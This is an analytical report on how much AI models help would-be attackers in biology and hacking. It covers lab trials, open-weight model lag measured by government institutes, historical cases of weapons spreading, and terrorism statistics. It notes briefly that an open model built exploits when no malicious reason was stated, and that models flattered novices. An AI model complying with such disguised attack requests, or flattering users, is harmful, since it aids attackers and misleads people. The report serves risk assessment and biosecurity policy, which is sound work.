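The largest public trial of hands-on work took place in 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

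Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The five tasks ranged from measuring liquids and growing cells to assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling success or cutting it by three-quarters. AI seemed to help more with the easier work. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.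 It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It suggests that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

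At these rates, about 66 of 1,000 similar novices would complete the core sequence with the internet alone, and about 87 would with AI, within a range of 45 to 155. The central estimate is therefore an increase of 21 people, and treating all 1,000 AI users as newly capable would overstate it almost fiftyfold. At the top of the range, the overstatement would be elevenfold. Even the 87 who finished would not be capable attackers, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the steps separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything and make the whole process work.

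The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The results are evidence against an elevenfold gain from the models of mid-2025, but not against a twofold one.

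### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing rather than reading. Some of the trial's results fit this view. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show techniques more directly than text. Heavy users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than light users.

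Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their reanalysis of the participants' conversations, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models of 2025 often gave wrong advice, including the wrong materials and method. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. In a companion piece, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on some 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that a lack of practice is a weak safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

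If wrong advice was the main obstacle, newer models have already removed part of it, and the trial's estimate is out of date. If the main obstacle was manual skill, better advice will help less. The reanalysis can't show which it was, because it measured the quality of the advice and not what a novice could do with it.

Most of the work in the trial relied on models available by June 2025. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and today's models are about 18 months newer than those available at the start. People can also now use better models than those in the trial without a company's permission. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. On either figure, a model that anyone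 can now download matches closed models from about a year after the trial began.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and says that a shortage of people with the skills to organise them is a bigger obstacle than cost. It also notes that long, rigorous trials don't fit companies' model release schedules, so their results will usually describe models that users have already replaced.

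### Tests on a screen

AI helps novices much more when the task involves no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. Because only part of the study was randomised, differences between the people in each group could explain some of the results.

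Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to over 17 percent with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 percent.

On a virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts without it. The novices beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 percent of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

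AI made no clear difference on one virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. AI users scored 53 percent and participants without AI scored 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's benefit comes from finding the right source, though an omission in the instructions makes these scores less reliable.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices using AI scored 25 percent. People who distrusted correct answers or didn't know what to ask lost much of the benefit. An AI agent that acts without supervision would avoid that loss in purely digital work, but laboratory work still needs a person to do the physical steps.

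### Developers' own trials

AI companies run smaller trials before releasing a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of Anthropic's, with results that differ by type of task. It gives a ratio of 2.53 between people with Claude Opus 4 and people without it, and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials concerned the acquisition of biological weapons and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. An eight-person laboratory pilot found no evidence that Claude helped, but a trial that small could have detected only a very large effect.

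Later exercises suggest that AI helps trained people more than it helps beginners. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that when Google and Anthropic asked experts to probe Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement. AI companies have nevertheless become less confident that their models are safe. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic said it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world.

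The developer Reflection instead compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with one of the two models, without knowing which. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements that a successful protocol would need. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

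That comparison suits the question of diffusion better than a comparison with the internet. Once a strong open-weight model is available, another release widens the pool only if it helps people do something they couldn't do with the first. A developer could misuse this reasoning, though, because a series of models that each add a little could together add a lot.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from different studies, because some come from written tests and others from laboratory work. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 for plans and Active Site's ratio of 1.42 for laboratory tasks don't show that Opus 4 helped more than the models at Active Site, which included Opus 4.

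### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In cybersecurity, most of the evidence comes from testing models without human participants. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks, finding an older closed model that scored about as well as the new open one, and counting the months between their releases. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

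The comparison uses 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for a technically minded beginner to suitable for someone with over ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

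AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Compromising it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this range as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released.

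AISI's overall estimate in July 2026 was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the longer figure, from the simulated networks, as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall halfway through an attack because it can't hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan, and the scores don't distinguish the two. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

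The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. This partly makes up for DeepSeek's lower ability, but only if the attempts sometimes succeed and nobody notices the failures.

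### Other measurements of the lag

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was well behind the newest closed models. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 21 percent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that asked it to build such attacks without saying why.

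AISI and CAISI then jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32 percent overall in July, while the top US models averaged 76 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A gap in scores can't be converted directly into a lag in months. If closed models have just improved suddenly, as they did in spring 2026, an open-weight model can score far below the newest ones and still match a closed model only a few months older than itself.

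In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The newest measurement, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes three new simulated networks with stronger protection. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November. The model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" while freely available models have become more capable.

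| Source | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
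| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

The agreement is close for such different methods, but the matches are approximate. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on one of the new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With ten attempts each, the true success rates could be from about 7 to 65 percent for Kimi and 3 to 56 percent for Mythos. The match between the two models is more convincing because it held on all three networks.

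How much a lag matters also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind the frontier can handle tasks between a half and a third as long as the frontier model can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

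### The hardest simulated network

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, the two OpenAI models could break into a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed attempt, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

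GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version.

An open-weight model of the same ability would have no lasting safeguards. If the lag stays at four to seven months, such a model will appear within about half a year of GPT-6 Astra's release. The July measurements can't confirm that forecast, since AISI said at the time that they didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are the first good evidence that one has.

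Access to such a model comes closer to making someone a capable actor in hacking than in biology, because the model carries out the steps itself and the user doesn't need manual skill or a laboratory. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of a successful Kimi run at about $42. Counting downloads would still overstate the number of capable attackers, because AISI's specialists set up the agent and its tools, and The Last Ones starts with the attacker already having access to the network. A trial in which novices had to set up an open-weight model and its tools and get into the network themselves would show how much skill the user still needs.

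### No equivalent figure for biology

None of these measurements of lag covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its own to other fields. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them, in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI graded whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct, so the result measures safeguards rather than ability.

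Open-weight models trail closed ones by three or four months in general ability, which suggests that biological knowledge also reaches them quickly. But even an exact figure for the lag in biological knowledge would not measure what people can do with the models. In Active Site's trial, people with access to models that beat most virologists on a written test did no better at the core laboratory work than people without access. To measure the lag in what users can do, researchers would have to run the same trial with an open-weight model and older closed ones, and find the closed model that helped novices as much as the open-weight one did.

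### From ability to attacks

Trials with volunteers measure ability but not intent. Transformer notes that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people to doctoral level in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Volunteers may also differ from attackers in persistence. A paid student stops when an eight-week trial ends, while someone with a grievance might continue for years or give up in a few days.

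Most trials also focus on novices, although most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people. A disgruntled virologist needs no help with basic technique, and might gain most from advice on an unfamiliar specialism. GovAI calls for trials with experts, which are harder to design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that organised groups can pool skills, and that insiders can bypass many of the checks that would stop a stranger. AI may add little to a state programme relative to its size, but that could still matter more than a big improvement to an amateur's work.

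Nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the effect on real attackers, as GovAI acknowledges. Active Site's participants had a stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy, which made success easier. But they couldn't ask a friend for help or study at home, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. The simulated networks omit people who would notice an intruder and shut the attack down, so a model that succeeds there may not be able to break into a well-defended company.

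An average success rate also doesn't show who benefits from AI. Suppose that 7 percent of novices with AI succeed in an eight-week trial. Each novice might have had a 7 percent chance, in which case someone who tried five times would have about a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The pool of potential attackers would then include anyone stubborn enough to keep trying, and each further year of access would add risk. Alternatively, 7 percent might have the aptitude to succeed every time, while the rest never will. The pool would then be small, and the others would add no risk however long they kept the model. Hong and colleagues found no groups that benefited more than others, but they could check only the cell-growing task because too few people finished the harder ones. Giving the same participants a second eight weeks would help to distinguish the two possibilities. About 7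 percent of those who failed the first time would succeed if everyone has the same chance, and almost none would if success depends on aptitude.

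## Past cases of destructive capabilities reaching new hands

Past cases give some evidence of what people do once they have a new capability, while trials with volunteers and simulated networks measure what they could do with it. The table compares four weapons or methods that spread beyond their first users.

| | Nuclear weapons | Anthrax as a terrorist weapon | EternalBlue, a hacking tool | Hijacking of US aircraft |
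|---|---|---|---|---|
| First holder | United States | State weapons programmes | US National Security Agency | A lone hijacker in 1961 |
| Time before use | Three weeks after the first test | Decades before a terrorist group tried | Under two weeks from leak to mass infections | None |
| Later users | None in war | Two known | Two major attackers, perhaps many others | 131 more attempts by the end of 1972 |
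| Defenders' response | Deterrence, treaties, inspections | Pathogen controls, vaccine stockpiles | A patch, one month before the leak | Screening of all passengers from 1973 |
| Most harm came from | The first user | The second user | Probably the second major attack | Later hijackings |

### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, then dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later and another on Nagasaki three days after that. The two bombs killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki.

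The first country to hold nuclear weapons did all the wartime harm, but the case doesn't fit a first-attacker structure, because a nuclear attack today could kill as many people as the first ones did, or far more. Later holders did no such harm because they didn't attack, and deterrence is probably much of the reason. The United States used the bomb when no other country could reply in kind. A government has cities that an enemy can destroy in return, whereas a small group in hiding may have nothing comparable to lose.

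Even for states, the record of non-use is compatible with a substantial risk. The eight later holders have had nuclear weapons for a combined 440 years or so. If each had a 0.6 percent chance per year of using one, there would still be a 7 percent chance of no use in all that time. Across the eight countries, that rate would mean a nuclear attack about every 20 years on average.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

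The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek counts this programme and the anthrax letters of 2001 as the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread such weapons as an aerosol. The count leaves out cruder methods, such as putting salmonella in salad bars, as followers of the guru Rajneesh did in Oregon in 1984.

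Aum's biological weapons failed, but according to Bleek, repeated failure did not dissuade the group. It had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*).

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examined the sect's difficulties in making these weapons, drawing on extensive interviews with members, including some on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented the first edition, he explained the contrast by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, Aum lacked the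 practical skill that AI coaching did not clearly provide in the 2025 laboratory trial.

Aum's switch to sarin also complicates the case for restriction. A group that can't get one weapon may use another, in which case the restriction prevents only the difference in harm between the two. That difference can still be enormous. Sarin killed 13 people in Tokyo, while a contagious virus might have killed millions.

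The anthrax letters went to news organisations and members of the US Congress in autumn 2001 and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, Ivins already had the skill and materials that Aum lacked, so limits on what the public can learn from an AI model would not have stopped him.

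Anthrax rarely passes between people, so each attack adds its own victims and the risk is per-actor. That risk has been very low. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could make a virus today, and many more could presumably grow bacteria, yet Bleek's count contains only two attempts. But two are too few to estimate the rate reliably. If attempts occur independently at a constant rate, two in about 36 years is compatible with anything from one every five years to one every 150 years.

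### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used it secretly for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a copy.

Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018) reports that Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April, and the WannaCry attack began on 12 May. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. It spread by itself to more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries. NotPetya, which destroyed data while posing as ransomware, followed on 27 June.

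Misuse of the leak began before WannaCry. *The Shadow Brokers*, an encyclopedia article about the group, reports over 200,000 infected systems within two weeks of the leak's publication. Check Point's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) puts the number at more than 400,000 before WannaCry. Nobody knows whether one attacker or many caused these infections, even though the case is well studied.

The second major attack, NotPetya, probably did more damage than the first, WannaCry. A White House estimate put NotPetya's cost at about $10 billion, while common estimates for WannaCry range from $4 billion to $8 billion. EternalBlue did not cause all of NotPetya's damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. Still, enough networks remained vulnerable for a second major attack after six weeks of worldwide publicity about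 WannaCry, so the harm was closer to per-actor than to first-attacker.

Defenders had a head start, apparently thanks to the NSA. Gianpaolo Russo notes that Microsoft cancelled its February patches and then fixed the flaw in March, when the Shadow Brokers had shown only screenshots of file names. He infers that the tool's original owners had warned the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency told Microsoft, but not the public, about the leak.

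The secrecy gave users little reason to hurry. *ETERNALBLUE* (Ullrich, 2017), written on the day of the leak, noted that Microsoft's March bulletin had described the flaws as not in use by attackers. Ullrich's organisation, SANS, kept its public alert at the lowest level because a patch existed. WannaCry came just over eight weeks after the patch, and full installation takes nine weeks in Landolt's model of the race between attackers and defenders. A longer delay before the leak would have protected more computers, but so would a public warning that made people install the patch sooner.

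The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Both countries have nuclear weapons that they have not used in war, but their hackers used a leaked cyber tool within weeks of the leak. Deterrence therefore depends on the weapon as well as on who holds it, because a cyberattack is easier to deny than a nuclear strike and much less likely to bring a devastating response.

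### The hijackings of 1968 to 1972

Hijacking an airliner took little skill in the 1960s. Koerner writes in *The Year of the Skyjacker* that even in 1972, American passengers could walk to the gate without showing a boarding pass. Landes counts eight hijackings and attempted hijackings of US aircraft from 1961 to 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and one in 1973 in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*.

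Many hijackers were copying others. In November 1971, a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Seventeen people tried something similar, demanding over $300,000 on average. Three died in shootings, and the authorities caught the other 14.

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) describe an earlier study by Holden that measured this imitation. Each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two more attempts, and each successful hijacking for transport, usually to Cuba, led to an average of 0.75. Failed hijackings led to none. Defences that make attacks fail should therefore also prevent imitations. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of success for a typical hijacking to Cuba fell from 86 to 50 percent after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Using Holden's figure of 0.75, that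 drop would reduce the average chain of attempts, including the first, from 2.8 to 1.6.

The US government required airlines to screen all passengers and hand luggage from 5 January 1973, and signed a treaty with Cuba on the punishment of hijackers the following month. Landes estimates that without the screening and the greater risk of capture, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by late 1976, in addition to the 11 that occurred. He also tested whether hijacking had simply gone out of fashion, using foreign hijackings to measure its popularity. Halving foreign hijackings in the peak years would have cut American ones by 15 to 19 percent, while raising the chance of capture from 45 to 80 percent would have cut them by 55 to 63 percent.

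The evidence on terrorists is weaker. Dugan and colleagues found that after metal detectors were introduced, the rate of new attempts fell by 63 percent among hijackers without political demands. Their estimate for terrorists is a 47 percent fall, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 76 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. They conclude that the policies had no effect on terrorists, but the sample was too small to show whether terrorists responded differently from other hijackers.

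Screening cost about 26 cents per passenger in 1974 dollars, or $3 million to $9 million for each hijacking prevented. Landes called the costs enormous, which was reasonable for the hijackings he studied, since most ended without mass deaths. No hijackings began in the United States from 1991 to 1999. Then, on 11 September 2001, 19 men took small knives through airport security, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The worst use of hijacking came 40 years after the first American case, and no calculation based on earlier hijackings would have predicted it.

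### How deaths are spread across attacks

Statisticians have asked whether attacks as deadly as those of 2001 fit the pattern of smaller ones. Clauset and Young found in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* that the frequency of attacks falls with their severity x roughly as x^(−α), with α close to 2. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) estimated in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that α is 2.38 (standard error 0.06) for attacks that killed at least 12 people. They suspect that large attacks looked too common in the early data because the database contained few domestic attacks before 1998.

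With α at 2.4, the chance that an attack kills at least x people falls as x^(−1.4), so raising x tenfold makes such attacks about 25 times rarer. If the formula held exactly, the deadliest tenth of attacks above the threshold would account for about half of the deaths, and the deadliest hundredth for just over a quarter. The attack on New York in 2001 killed 2,749 people, about 7 percent of all deaths in the database from 1968 to mid-2006. Total deaths from ordinary terrorism therefore depend on the number of attacks as well as on a few extreme ones.

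Casualties are spread far more unevenly across chemical and biological attacks. The database contains only 19 such attacks that killed or injured anyone, and the Tokyo sarin attack accounts for 96 percent of the casualties. Clauset and colleagues think its recorded toll of about 5,000 is too high, but even a toll of 1,000 would be 84 percent of the total. A single attack can dominate the total for any heavy-tailed harm, so the dominance of the Tokyo attack doesn't make this a first-attacker risk.

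Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the September 11 attack on New York had been. They removed that attack from the data, fitted several curves to the rest and calculated the chance of at least one such event between 1968 and 2007, which was 11 to 35 percent depending on the curve. So although the attack was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest, it was not extremely unlikely. They also forecast the chance of another attack that deadly between 2012 and 2021.

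| Deadly attacks per year, worldwide | Chance of an attack that large in ten years, power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

Each column follows the first-attacker formula, 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ is proportional to the total number of attacks. In the middle row of the power-law column, halving the number of attacks would lower the chance from 46 to 27 percent. Reducing ordinary terrorism would therefore also reduce the risk of an extreme attack, provided both come from the same process. For comparison, the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) reports 2,944 terrorist incidents in 2025, not all of them deadly, and 5,582 deaths.

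The choice of curve changes the forecast severalfold, and the data can't show which curve is right. In 2007, Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal curve, which gives the lowest risk, but Clauset and Woodard later found that it fitted the deadliest attacks about as well as the power law did. In a *Discussion* of Clauset and Woodard's paper, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data. In two of six set-ups, intervals meant to contain the true chance of a catastrophe 90 percent of the time did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. In one of those two, the method tended to overestimate the chance of extreme attacks.

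Later work supports the general pattern but not a universal exponent. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) fitted power laws to 273 armed conflicts and 60 terrorist groups and found exponents clustered around 2.5. For 95 percent of the conflicts, the exponent lay between 1.6 and 4.0. With an exponent of 1.6, events at least ten times as deadly are four times as rare, while with an exponent of 4.0 they are a thousand times as rare.

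These records also bear on Robin Hanson's doubt that small groups are becoming more destructive. Clauset and colleagues found that the deadliest attacks occurred every 6.9 days on average from 1977 to 1997 and every 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006, a difference well within normal variation. But they also found that bombings had become deadlier over the decades.

AI could change the pattern by making attackers better planners. In a simple model by Clauset and colleagues, a planned attack becomes deadlier the longer its planners work on it, while the authorities stop a steady share of plots. The exponent of 1.4 is then the rate at which plots fail divided by the rate at which they grow deadlier. If AI made that growth 40 percent faster, the exponent would fall to 1. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share that kill 2,750 or more would rise from one in 2,600 to one in 275. The model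 is speculative. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) obtains a similar exponent from the way terrorist cells merge and break up, and in that model faster planning need not change the exponent.

### What a few cases can show

The cases show that misuse can follow a leak within days, that a large pool of capable people may contain very few attackers, and that the first attack need not be the worst. They can't show how often each happens. White (2013), in another *Discussion* of Clauset and Woodard's paper, illustrates this problem using assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864, relying only on the past, would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. The same method in 1902 would have predicted five for the twentieth century, but there was one.

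Famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians write much more about capabilities that somebody used than about those that spread without incident. The opposite bias applies to the worst outcomes. If an attack had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so any surviving record would show no such attack whether the risk had been small or large. None of the four cases can therefore test the purest first-attacker structure, in which one attack ends civilisation.

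None of these attackers had AI help. It would have mattered least for hijacking, which needed little skill, and most for Aum, which wanted to attack and kept trying after it failed. EternalBlue is the closest precedent for an open-weight model that can hack by itself. The NSA's programmers had done the hardest part, and nobody could recall the tool once it was public. Attackers still had to build their own malware around it, which an AI agent could now do for them.

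## Cyberattacks after powerful AI models became freely available in 2026

In April 2026, only organisations chosen by Anthropic could use the AI model that was best at breaking into computers. By November, anyone could download a model about as good. The months in between are a natural experiment on the value of delay, but a rough one, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the first model had been public from the start, and because spending on security rose sharply over the same period.

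| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to members of Project Glasswing, who use it to search for flaws in important software | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5, along with Fable 5, a public version with safeguards | 2.1 |
| Mid-June | The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the parameters of GLM-5.2 | 2.3 |
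| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 but holds back its parameters for two weeks | 4.2 |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's parameters | 4.7 |
| 21 October | The developers of PHP, a programming language behind most websites, disclose two serious flaws | 6.5 |
| November | Moonshot publishes the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 to 8 |

In March, Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, it hoped to get the worst flaws fixed before attackers had a similar model. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that the programme grew to roughly 200 organisations, including Amazon, Google and the Linux Foundation.

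### How much time defenders had

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said defenders had six to 12 months before abilities comparable to those of Mythos Preview became widely available. GLM-5.2 appeared about ten weeks after Mythos Preview, and Sivesind took it as a sign that the defenders' head start was already over. But the independent test Sivesind cites covered only one kind of flaw, and it compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, not with Mythos. AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February.

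GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos 5. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking skills developed faster during training than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests, it matched Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but completed only 58 percent as many tasks that required a working attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks.

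Defenders therefore had almost five months before attackers could download a model about as good at finding flaws, and seven or eight months before they could download one about as good at carrying out complete attacks. Amodei's range begins in November if counted from May, so his shorter estimate was about right.

Limiting Mythos to selected partners accounted for only two months of this delay, after which Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public. The rest came from keeping the parameters private while competitors caught up. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says he thinks wide access with strict safeguards would probably have been fine from the start. If so, those two months of restricted access prevented little misuse.

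Governments and rival companies also changed the length of the head start. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, and about 100 vetted organisations got Mythos 5 back two weeks later. The order took the model away from defenders as well as attackers. Z.ai added two weeks to the head start by holding back GLM-5.3's parameters, a tenth of the time between Mythos Preview and the open release. Selected security partners could use the model during those weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

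### What defenders did with the time

By late May, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Sivesind, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 25 security flaws in its Firefox browser in January, about 65 a month in February and March, and 423 in April. Wiblin attributes the February increase to an automated search system that used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and much of the April increase to running the system with Mythos, which found 271 flaws.

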